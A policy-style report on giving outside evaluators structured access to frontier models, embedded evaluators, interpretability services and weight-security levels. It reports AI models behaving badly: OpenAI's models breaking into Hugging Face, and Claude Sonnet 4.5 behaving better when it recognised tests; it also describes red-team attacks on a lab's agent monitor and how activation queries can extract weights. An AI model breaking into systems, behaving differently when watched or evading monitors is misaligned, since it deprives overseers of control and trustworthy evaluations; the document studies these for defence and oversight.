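Structured access means access through an interface the developer has designed to allow useful work but prevent misuse and copying. An early proposal, GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial customers get.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what such a login should offer. Many evaluations needed only the ability to sample from the model, preferably after fine-tuning. But researchers expected this level of access to become inadequate as models improved, and some had already dropped projects because they couldn't get access to suitable models.

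Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs", interfaces with the following features:

- clear information about which model the researcher is using, its size and its training
- output probabilities and a choice of methods for selecting the next token
- versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with details of how it works
- families of related models that differ in size or training

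None of this requires the weight files. Interpretability research needs more access, including the ability to inspect and change activations and weights. The researchers agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for evaluation, but disagreed about how attainable they are.

Charnock and colleagues have since proposed three levels of outside access. AL1, which might suit a minor update, gives testers query access and minimal information. AL2, for a model clearly more capable than the last, adds probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's own data and some view of the activations. AL3, for a step change in capability, adds gradients, the ability to change activations and fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function. Each higher level also gives testers more information about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own tests.

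The levels make it easier to compare what companies offer, but they don't measure the risk of theft. A company could provide AL3 through reviewed jobs that return a few averages, or through a notebook on a machine that holds the weights, and the notebook carries a much higher risk of theft. A loss function written by a tester needs the same review as one written by a researcher.

Casper and colleagues describe a flexible query API that gives the tester complete access to a mock model and mock data. She develops her test there, then submits it for approval to run on the real model and data. Casper and colleagues say that making such interfaces comprehensive, flexible and secure at once is an open problem, and they suggest a process for settling disputes over requests that a developer refuses.

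When no interface gives enough access, the tester can work on the company's premises, as inspectors do at nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors may pose less risk of passing on know-how than employees do, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Time has often been scarcer than technical access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

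For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which customers could not use, and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Testers can test a monitor by running agents under it, without reading the model's weights.

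After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two people from METR and one from another safety group investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Extra staff and time would have helped them more than a copy of the model.

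The break-in also strengthened the case for evaluators who work inside a company throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model.

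In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". The first arrangements differed considerably.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a lower tier of access for narrow investigations and needs approval to publish.

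OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

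Critics think OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the choice of assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

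The public dispute is about staff, documents, scope and publication, and rarely about possession of the weights. Anthropic does not share the architecture with METR, so METR probably cannot open the weight files, which would reveal much of it. OpenAI lists "model checkpoints" among the resources it shares, but for Apollo Research this means querying intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

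Restricting employees' access to the weights also makes it easier to give outside testers the same access as employees. METR's ideal is for outside testers to have the access that an employee studying similar questions would have. That means giving outsiders the model if the company's own testers can copy checkpoints. If those testers instead work through an evaluation service, the company can let outsiders perform the same operations without giving anyone else a copy of the weights.

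### A specification for an evaluation service

A service for both groups should offer several versions of each model:

- the release candidate with all its safeguards
- the same weights with the filters off
- a helpful-only version
- a few earlier checkpoints, including some from reinforcement learning
- smaller models from the same family
- a mock model with random weights, for testing jobs

Bucknall and Trager ask for stable model versions, as does Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). The company could keep the tested versions available for a year after release so that other testers can repeat the work. These copies stay in the enclave and belong in the inventory.

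| Operation | What the tester sends | What comes back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Prompts and results from tools | Answers, and reasoning when needed | A daily allowance of text |
| Score | Questions with possible answers | Probabilities of those answers, or averages | A cap on the number of scores |
| Fine-tune | Examples and settings | A name for the new version | No download; deletion after the test |
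| Measure | A choice from a list of approved measurements | Averages or an error rate | Review of each new measurement |
| Run a job | A program tested on the mock model | Results in an agreed format | Code review and two approvals |

Fine-tuned and helpful-only versions are dangerous even when nobody can copy them, so access to them should expire when the test ends and work only from approved machines. The tester's organisation also needs controls. METR (2026) describes periodic reviews of who has access, security tests at least once a year, and automatic escalation of any alert that staff leave unresolved for 12 hours.

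The service should log who ran each operation, when, on which model version, and how many bytes it returned. But a full log of the prompts would give the company the test questions, and the company could then train the model to pass. The enclave can encrypt the prompts with a key split between the company and the tester, so neither can open the log alone. An automatic monitor inside the enclave can still look for misuse, such as a tester asking for help with a real attack.

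Testers also need to know that they are testing the right model. A company might supply a safer version, by mistake or on purpose, or keep training the model after the test. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

A tester without the weight files can't hash them herself, but the enclave can. Before testing starts, the company gives her a signed list of the hashes of the weights, the filters and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). For each batch of tests, the enclave returns her results with the hashes of everything it loaded, signed by the hardware as in attestation. If the hashes match the list, she knows which files produced her results, provided she trusts the hardware and the signed code that does the hashing.

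The same hashes can link the model that was tested to the one customers use. When the company quantizes the model for customers, the file and its hash change, so the quantization job should sign a record of both the old and new hashes. The serving machines can then report the new hash. Any later training breaks this link, and the tester can ask to repeat the most important tests.

She can make a rougher check without special hardware. During the evaluation, she records the probabilities the model gives to 200 secret sentences. After release, the company scores the same sentences on the model customers use. Different chips and number formats cause small differences, but a changed model will usually differ by more. Quantization also shifts the probabilities, so she should take the first measurements on the quantized version. This check relies on the company to run the right model the second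 time. If customers can see probabilities, she can instead score the sentences herself through an ordinary account under another name.

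## Research on the model's internals

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal computation produces the behaviour that most evaluators measure. For example, they might ask whether a model has recognised a test, or which words in a prompt made it refuse. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, observe that these experiments share a pattern in which researchers insert their own code between the steps of the model's computation. That code usually runs in the same process that holds the weights.

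Research on the model's internals is the hardest to enclose because the code keeps changing. A researcher looks at a plot, changes a line of code and looks again, perhaps dozens of times a day. She can't send the code for review in advance because she doesn't yet know what she will try. Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside weight enclaves, where their draft allows only signed code and bans interactive coding.

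### Five operations

Much of the work consists of a few operations that researchers repeat with different prompts, layers and settings.

| Operation | What a fixed operation can return | When it needs custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | Averages, or how well a simple test separates two groups of prompts | For a new kind of summary |
| Changing activations during a run | The new answer, or the change in its score | When the change follows a new rule |
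| Computing gradients | The activations with the largest estimated effects | For a new quantity to explain |
| Training a dictionary of features | A quality report and examples of each feature | For a new design of dictionary |
| Reading weight matrices | A few summary numbers per matrix | For most other questions |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model distinguishes tests from real use. She collects 1,000 prompts from each, and a program records the activations after every layer. The program then trains a probe for each layer to separate the two groups. A probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. If a probe classifies 95 per cent of new prompts correctly, that layer contains information about whether a prompt is a test. An approved job can do this and return one accuracy figure for each of 120 layers, a total of 480 bytes.

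A probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, a model that reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the names are swapped, it should continue with "John". Researchers can copy one layer's activations from the run with swapped names into the original run. If the answer changes to "John", those activations carry the information about who receives the drink. The enclave needs to return only the difference between the scores for the two names.

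Testing every activation separately would take too long. If each of the model's 120 layers had 16,384 activations, the number in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, instead of the 26,400 assumed earlier, there would be about 2 million activations per token, and each would need its own run.

With gradients, one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of changing each activation. If the gradient of Mary's score with respect to an activation is 0.5, lowering that activation by 2 should lower the score by about 1. The estimates can be wrong for large changes, so an approved program can use the estimates to rank all 2 million activations, then test the top 100 by changing them and return an 800-byte list.

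### Dictionaries of features

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers to represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that each correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or a mistake in computer code. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes each set of activations with only a few of those features.

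For example, suppose a layer has two activations, with values 3 and 4, and a dictionary contains the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C describe the activations exactly. The training loss is the squared error of the description plus a penalty on the total strength of its features. The first description has a total strength of 7 and the second has 5, so training favours the second. If C responds mainly to legal language, the researcher has found a feature she can interpret.

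Training a dictionary takes a lot of text, since a feature that appears once in a million tokens appears only 1,000 times in a billion. The activations of one layer for a billion tokens take up:

16,384 × 2 bytes × 1 billion = 33 TB

The activations take up 33 TB, which is 33 times the size of the example model at one byte per weight. Sending them out at the outbound limit of 16 kB per second would take 65 years, so the dictionary has to be trained inside the enclave. The job doesn't need to store all the activations, because it can discard each batch after training on it.

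The finished dictionary is also too large to send out freely. Each feature needs one list of 16,384 numbers to detect it and another to write it back into the activations. A dictionary of a million features therefore takes up 66 GB at two bytes per number, and would take 47 days to send out. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* described a dictionary of about 34 million features for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. That dictionary would take up 2.2 TB at the width assumed here.

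A researcher mainly wants to know what each feature responds to, and she usually judges this from the passages that activate it most strongly. If she already has the text, the enclave can send the positions of the top 20 passages for each feature instead of the passages themselves. At four bytes for each position and four for each activation strength, the data for a million features takes up 160 MB, which the enclave can send in under three hours.

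A transcoder is a related dictionary that takes the input to part of a layer and predicts that part's output. It lets a researcher trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. A good transcoder also approximates the computation of the weights it replaces, so a thief could learn more from it than from a list of examples. The enclave should keep both kinds of dictionary inside and let researchers refer to features by number.

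A fixed operation can train either kind as long as the design is standard. The researcher chooses the layer, the number of features and the penalty. Someone inventing a new design needs custom code but can develop most of it on an open model.

### How a few harmless numbers can reveal weights

Some questions concern the weights directly, such as how strongly a feature in one layer feeds a feature in another. In the simplest case, a program multiplies the first feature's list of numbers by the weight matrix between the two layers, then multiplies the result by the second feature's list to get the strength as a single number.

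This operation is unsafe if the user can supply the lists, even though it looks like an ideal fixed operation. Suppose her first list is all zeros except for a 1 in the fifth position, and her second is all zeros except for a 1 in the eighth. The answer is then the weight that connects the fifth input to the eighth output. She could read the whole matrix by moving the two 1s through every pair of positions.

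A user who can both change and record activations can extract the model's weights. If she sets the input to a matrix multiplication to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the output is one column of the matrix. After 16,384 runs she has the complete matrix, which takes up 537 MB and could be exported within the outbound limit in about nine hours. The limit still protects the full model, because the model contains many such matrices, but the service should make it harder to extract even one.

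A service can prevent the simplest attacks by accepting only features from its own dictionaries and returning scores instead of raw activations. It must also limit the number of queries, because each exact answer still gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, and an attacker could collect many of these over time. For other work on the weight matrices, someone usually has to review a custom program.

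### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service developed by Northeastern University, lets researchers run these experiments remotely on models it hosts. They use it through NNsight, an open-source Python package. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes this as access to a large model "without taking custody of the weights".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their experiment activates three neurons in one layer, which makes the model reverse the meaning of its answer. In simplified form, it looks like this:

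```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote = True):
    model.layer[16].neurons[394, 5490, 8929] = 10
    scores = model.output.save()

print(most_likely_token(scores))
```

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight turns the indented lines into an intervention graph instead of running them on the researcher's computer. The graph is a list of operations, with links showing where each takes a value from the model and where it puts one back. It has no loops, because an edit can't depend on a value that the model computes only after the edit. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.

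NDIF already has the model loaded, split across several machines if it is large. Each machine receives the full graph and runs the operations for its own part of the model. NDIF then gathers the values the researcher marked with `save` and returns them. In this example, the most likely next word changes from something like "truth" to something like "lie".

The example also shows how to save bandwidth. It returns a two-byte score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens, or roughly 256 kB per position in the text. The researcher's computer then picks the token with the highest score. If the server picked it instead, it would need to send only that token, which takes a few bytes.

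Petals, an older system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF on a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it changed the activations and scored the results on the server. Through an exit of 16 kB per second, which is 3,750 times slower, only NDIF's approach would be practical.

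Remote experiments can be faster than running a local copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured a roughly constant network delay across models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. From about 3 billion parameters upwards, the remote experiments ran faster than the same experiments on the researchers' own computing node. Researchers using the service also don't have to wait for the model to load. Before sending an experiment, NNsight can check on the researcher's computer that the array sizes are compatible, which catches many mistakes without using the model.

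### What NDIF has and hasn't tested

NDIF runs on Nvidia H200 and A40 accelerators at the University of Illinois and is free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Its largest listed model is Llama 3.1 405B, and researchers can also ask NDIF to load specific checkpoints. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories as users, and it counts 32 papers that used the service. A European counterpart, described in *eDIF* (2025), is set up the same way. Researchers can therefore do real interpretability work remotely, on models at least approaching frontier size.

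However, all of NDIF's language models are open, so it has never had to keep weights secret from its users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users can't access the model's parameters directly and instead work with a copy of them. This stops one person's experiment from damaging another's, but it doesn't prevent theft, because a thief only needs a copy. NNsight's current version also lets users write ordinary Python against any internal value, and a company can't automatically check such code for leaks with much confidence.

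A company could adapt the idea for an enclave by allowing only a short list of operations. A program could then inspect each graph before it runs, reject any link that leads straight from a weight to a saved value, and add up the size of everything the researcher asked to save. These checks are easier with a graph than with arbitrary code, because the graph shows every step in advance.

Even so, researchers would be combining approved operations in orders that nobody had reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues consider this composition problem unsolved for AI hardware. A company aiming at SL5 should therefore start by offering complete measurements, such as "train a probe" or "patch this layer and return the score". It could let researchers combine operations freely on less valuable models and learn from what they try.

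### Dividing the work

Researchers can do most of their exploration on open models, where they can still work in notebooks and change any of the code. *The Fabric* also describes developing code on a small local model before running it on a large one, though for a different reason. On the frontier model, researchers would use a library of reviewed operations, and a small cleared group would handle anything the library can't do.

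Suppose a researcher suspects that the frontier model behaves better when it recognises a test. She spends three weeks with open models and finds that a probe works best about two-thirds of the way through the layers. She also finds that subtracting the probe's pattern from the activations makes a model act as if it were in real use. She then sends her 2,000 prompts to the enclave. The library trains a probe for each layer of the frontier model, subtracts the pattern at five strengths while the model attempts 500 tasks, and returns the rate of bad behaviour at each strength. The results, including 20 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, take up 0.8 MB and can leave the enclave in less than a minute.

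The probe may work equally well in every layer, including the first. That would suggest it has learned some difference in wording between her two sets of prompts. She can fix the prompts and rerun the same operations without a review. If she wants to measure something new, such as which earlier tokens the model uses when it recognises a test, someone has to add an operation or run her code for her.

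How much time the library saves depends on how often she needs new code. Suppose she wants to try 30 variations, each depending on the last result, which would take a day in a notebook. If every variation needed a new program, and each program took a day to review, they would take 30 working days. If 27 of them change only the prompts, the layer or a setting, the library can run those in a day, and the whole series takes about four. If half need new code, the series takes 16 days, and she has good reason to ask for other access.

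Before it withdraws anyone's access, a company can measure this share by using the library to try to reproduce each experimental result from a recent project. The library will probably suit projects that apply known methods to a new model, but not those that invent a method. The company can then add the missing operations that several people needed.

The cleared group needs enough time for the remaining questions. A group of six has about 120 working days a month in total. If 40 colleagues each bring one question a month and each question takes two days, the work takes 80 days. If they each bring two, it takes 160 days, and the queue grows every month. Adding people to the group would help, but it would also give more people access to the weights.

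The ban on interactive coding applies to this group as well. A company that follows the SL5 draft strictly would have to sign every program the group writes. Below SL5, the group could work interactively inside a guarded facility, on machines with no outside connection, and view plots there. If a question concerns only one of a model's 120 layers, the group can also limit what a session exposes by loading that layer and its recorded inputs on a separate machine, which then holds less than 1 per cent of the weights.

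### Whether this slows safety research

Safety researchers can reasonably object that interpretability is immature and may be one of the few ways to detect a model that hides its intentions. If so, slowing the research could do more harm than a somewhat higher risk of theft. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) argues that American AI companies hold back innovation in interpretability by blocking the access it requires. *eDIF* calls it "practically infeasible" to study the internals of closed models through their developers' commercial interfaces.

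Both complaints concern people outside the companies, who often have only query access. The complaints are a stronger argument for a better interface than for copying the weights. Bau and colleagues point to NDIF as a secure way to open up models, though Bau helped build it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer such access to closed models while protecting the parameters, but they haven't shown this in practice.

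One of Anthropic's own tools also supports the objection. Garçon, an internal system described in 2021, gave researchers access to large models through a service on a remote cluster, but still let them run arbitrary code to inspect the models. That flexibility was expensive because each user needed a separate copy of the model, whereas NDIF's users share one.

Some recent safety work also required access to the internals of the specific model being studied. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for features linked to recognising a test and suppressed them, according to the model's system card. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic could not have learned this about Claude by studying an open model. OpenAI's detectors, which check activations for every token during reinforcement learning,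 also have to work on the particular model they monitor.

A library could offer most of the operations in these examples (record, compare, suppress and test again). Researchers also first developed the methods behind them on smaller models. Anthropic published its work on feature dictionaries in 2023 using a one-layer model, and applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet the following year. But the published results leave out the failed attempts, and a researcher with a notebook has the greatest advantage during that part of the work.

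Limited access to weights is only one of the things that hold interpretability back. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Much better open models were available, so the engineering work and computing costs probably kept many researchers from using them. Tools have improved since then, but a company's own staff face similar engineering work when a model fills dozens of accelerators. A good shared library would save them from repeating that work for each project.

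A service that returns probe accuracies and feature examples could also let more people study the frontier model. Hundreds could use it, while RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows at most 50 people to work directly with the weights. The people most likely to lose out are the few who now invent methods on the frontier model itself, so they have the strongest claim to direct access.

Delays matter most just before a release, when a team may have only a few days to investigate a worrying result and a one-day review could use up much of that time. The company can prepare by testing its library on an earlier checkpoint, training the feature dictionaries before the final week and keeping reviewers on call. If the team still can't investigate in time, the company can postpone the release.

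## Introducing the changes: order, cost to research and checks

If a company withdrew everyone's access to the weights on the same day, much of its research would stop, because the services meant to replace that access would be new and unfinished. The changes also depend on each other. An outbound limit doesn't protect the weights if someone keeps a checkpoint on a laptop, and a rule that only signed programs may run beside the weights can't work while hundreds of researchers still run their own scripts there.

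### The order of work

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What researchers notice | Where RAND's 2024 levels first ask for something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unused permissions and copies | Later controls guard only the copies the company knows about | Almost nothing | SL2 |
| Put query and training services in front of the weights | Staff need a replacement before they lose access | New tools, with gaps at first | SL3 |
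| Require signed jobs | The services have replaced most private scripts | Reviews of new code | SL4 |
| Enforce the outbound limit in hardware | Traffic has fallen enough to fit | Less raw output | SL4 |
| Isolate the network and buildings | Everything else already works without outside connections | Changes to nearly all their work | SL5 |

The first step can start immediately. The invented company in the inventory had 73 copies of the weights outside its serving system. It would have 13 if it deleted the old weekly checkpoints and their backups, the researchers' working copies and the crash dumps, and replaced the fine-tuned versions with adapters. The company can suspend doubtful permissions for a month before removing them, so that anyone who needs one can ask for it back. Thiergart expected in 2025 that companies would increasingly keep weights only in data centres, which would also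 remove the copies on laptops.

The services should cover the most common work first, such as scoring models on tests, adapter training and quantization. Each team keeps its old access to the weights until the service has reproduced some of the team's recent results, and then loses that access on a date set in advance. Without that date, people will keep using both routes, and the service will have given attackers another way to reach the weights.

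The company can phase in signing by recording unsigned programs for a few weeks before blocking any. Suppose the machines record 400 programs, of which 300 are old versions of a few common tools and 80 do something a service already offers. That leaves 20 to review, which is manageable.

Measuring outbound traffic should begin in the first month, but the hard limit has to wait until monitors, graders and the agents' reasoning have moved inside the enclave.

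Isolation takes effect last, but the buildings and accelerator features it needs take the longest to prepare. A company that may want them in 2029 has to plan the buildings and talk to chip makers while it is still deleting old checkpoints.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". They favour a special-purpose design with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. They are probably right about defence against the most capable states, but a research cluster can't have fixed software. A company could harden its research cluster to about SL3 and put finished models that need more protection in a separate building. The first three steps would still be useful, because the new building would also need narrow interfaces and a complete list of copies.

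### RAND's SL3 framework and the option of SL5

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns one of the five security levels into a detailed framework, with 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed it so that a company can introduce the controls gradually within six to twelve months. The framework came out in August 2026, so no company has had time to test that estimate fully.

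RAND adapted the controls from a general catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency, so many of them probably concern ordinary security such as passwords and software updates. Besides interfaces that hinder copying and approval by several people, RAND's 2024 benchmark for the same level asks for these measures around the weights:

- The company stores weights centrally, on dedicated devices.
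- Code that touches the weights is simple and loads as little outside code as possible.
- Staff monitor sensitive operations, and programs look for unusual ones.
- The company frequently compares its systems with a known good configuration.

These measures cover the first two steps and much of the third. In a twelve-month plan, the inventory and deletions might take the first two months. The services could replace direct access between the second and eighth months, and code review could expand starting in the seventh month.

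The SL5 Task Force instead wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to construct a shielded building, design a chip or vet dozens of people, so all of that has to be done beforehand. The company could then spend the six months moving models into the building, lowering the outbound limit and ending exceptions. A company that hadn't reached SL3 might need another six to twelve months first.

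A rehearsal would show whether six months is realistic. One team could work for two weeks as if SL5 were already in force, with no internet, no notebooks running alongside the weights and two approvals for every sensitive job. The team would list what it couldn't do, and that list would be a better guide to the timetable than a plan made without a rehearsal.

Work on SL3 should carry over to SL5, because the documents for both levels build on the same NIST catalogue. The requirements may still change, since a workshop programme from NIST (2026) lists talks on both documents and on a government framework for AI data centre security in a single July session.

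### What it costs researchers

Published measurements cover computing overhead much better than staff productivity. Confidential computing slows well-configured inference by a few per cent, and OpenAI's monitoring increased the computing it covered by roughly 20 per cent. But no AI company appears to have published how much longer a research project takes when staff lose direct access to the weights. The experts who spoke to RAND gave widely different estimates of the cost of the strictest measures. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity than lower levels.

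US agencies must formally authorise software systems before using them, and their experience is a warning about review queues. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) reports complaints that the process is ineffective, slow and duplicative, and calls it a major barrier to getting advanced technology to the military. The process covers whole systems, so its delays are weak evidence of how long a 200-line research program would wait. But a company could easily create a similar process if it required a long form for every job and had several offices check the same thing.

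A queue gets much worse as reviewers approach full capacity. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula gives:

average days to a decision = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − requests per day)

Suppose a team can review 10 programs a day. With 8 requests a day, a decision takes half a day on average. With 9 it takes a day, and with 9.5 it takes two. The delay quadruples when requests rise by less than a fifth, so a company that wants quick reviews has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle. Moving common requests to a service shortens the queue without adding reviewers.

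The harm from a delay depends on the work. A researcher with two projects can switch to the other while she waits, but someone tracing a fault often can't, because each attempt depends on the result of the last one, as it does in much interpretability work.

Duplicate environments cost money but can save some of that time. A full-size copy of the example model with random weights fits on 16 accelerators. At the assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, running it all year costs about $280,000. The company also has to keep the duplicate's software identical to the enclave's, or programs that work in the duplicate will fail on the real weights.

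Some people will work around the rules. A researcher might keep an old checkpoint on a forgotten machine, or a maintainer might run colleagues' code under her own name so they can skip the queue. RAND asks companies at SL3 to enforce their policies through code instead of relying on people to comply. Enforcement through code stops many workarounds, and reviewing any that remain can reveal which operations the service still lacks. Official exceptions need an owner and an end date, because an exception granted "until the launch" can stay in place after the launch.

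The company can move teams to the new setup at different times to measure for itself how much the changes slow research. With eight teams, it might move two each month and compare their time from idea to result with that of the teams still waiting. Eight teams with different projects are too few to detect a small difference, but the comparison would show if the time doubled.

### Starting before it is urgent

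*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay addressed to a company's chief information security officer, argues that much of the preparation for an isolated network can begin early without hurting productivity. Some of this work takes time, such as laying cables before anyone uses them, and some reduces uncertainty. For example, the company can record, with employees' agreement, which websites they use at work, then look for a replacement for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia.

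The essay's third category is tools that engineers have to like. The security team offers a first version of a safer way to use the weights. Researchers try it, complain that it is too slow, and go back to their usual access while the team works on the next version. If the company waits until the threat is urgent, it will have to force everyone onto whatever it can build quickly.

This is a good argument for the services in particular, because their designers can't predict every operation that researchers need. But a trial gives no protection while the old access remains, and a company could let the trial run for years. The company could decide at the outset what would end it, such as the service reproducing 90 per cent of a team's recent experiments.

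Tools built early may also need rebuilding when model architectures or accelerators change. Sharing designs would reduce that waste. The think tank IFP recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility, which would let companies learn from failures there as well as from their own.

### Measures and theft exercises

A company needs figures for both protection and research, since it could improve either by neglecting the other. The numbers below are illustrative.

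| Measure | At the start | After a year | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with possession | 60 | 20 | It may leave out administrators and maintainers |
| Programs running beside the weights | 400 | 30 | One program may load hundreds of libraries |
| Copies outside the serving system | 73 | 13 | Scans can miss altered copies |
| Median time from idea to result | 2 days | 2 days | It hides a few very slow requests |
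| Emergency accesses per month | Not recorded | 2 | Zero may mean that people have found another way in |
| Theft exercises that succeed | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Real attackers may be more capable |

The median review time needs the most care to interpret. If nine requests take a day and the tenth takes a month, the median is still one day. It also leaves out ideas that researchers abandon because they expect a long review. The company should also report how long the slowest tenth of requests take and ask teams which ideas they have dropped.

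Theft exercises test whether the controls work together. The company places a dummy file of random numbers, the same size as the compressed model, in the enclave and asks a team to steal it. Each attempt starts from a different position, such as an ordinary researcher's account, a maintainer's account or a serving program that the attackers already control. The testers record how much of the file got out, how long the defenders took to notice and which control stopped the attempt.

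RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a well-funded, elite external team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests insider threats. SL4 adds manual and automated attempts to steal the weights. The automated attempts can run every night along a dozen known routes, so a configuration change that reopens one is detected by the next morning.

The detection times can also help the company set its outbound limit. If the defenders need three days to notice a theft, a thief limited to 16 kB per second will have copied less than 1 per cent of the 0.5 TB file by then, compared with about 10 per cent at 190 kB per second.

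A perfect score doesn't rule out a high rate of successful attacks. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because an attack that works that often fails ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Thirty failures lower that figure to about 10 per cent. Attempts by the same team aren't fully independent, since the team may overlook the same weakness every time.

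### Ideas that leave without the weights

One objection to this work is that a competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how the company made them. A short conversation may be enough to pass on an idea worth months of progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

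The study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely. It lists 44 ways to steal ideas, including six that RAND's study of weights did not cover, such as reading over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation. The participants worried most about people, such as an engineer who explains a training method to a friend at a conference.

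Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. The higher levels would greatly change ordinary research.

| Level | Examples of limits on research |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
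| ISL3 | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; no removable drives |
| ISL4 | No AI code assistants hosted elsewhere; remote work only from approved places; reviews of publications; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected ideas; nobody works across the top compartments; living quarters on site |

The participants agreed that compartments were needed but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were justified despite their drawbacks. ISL5 would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

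Protecting the weights doesn't protect the ideas, but a thief still has to train a model to use a stolen idea. Weights are also much easier to protect, because the restrictions apply to a few systems instead of everyone's conversations and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. They also say that protecting ideas requires protecting the models, since the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

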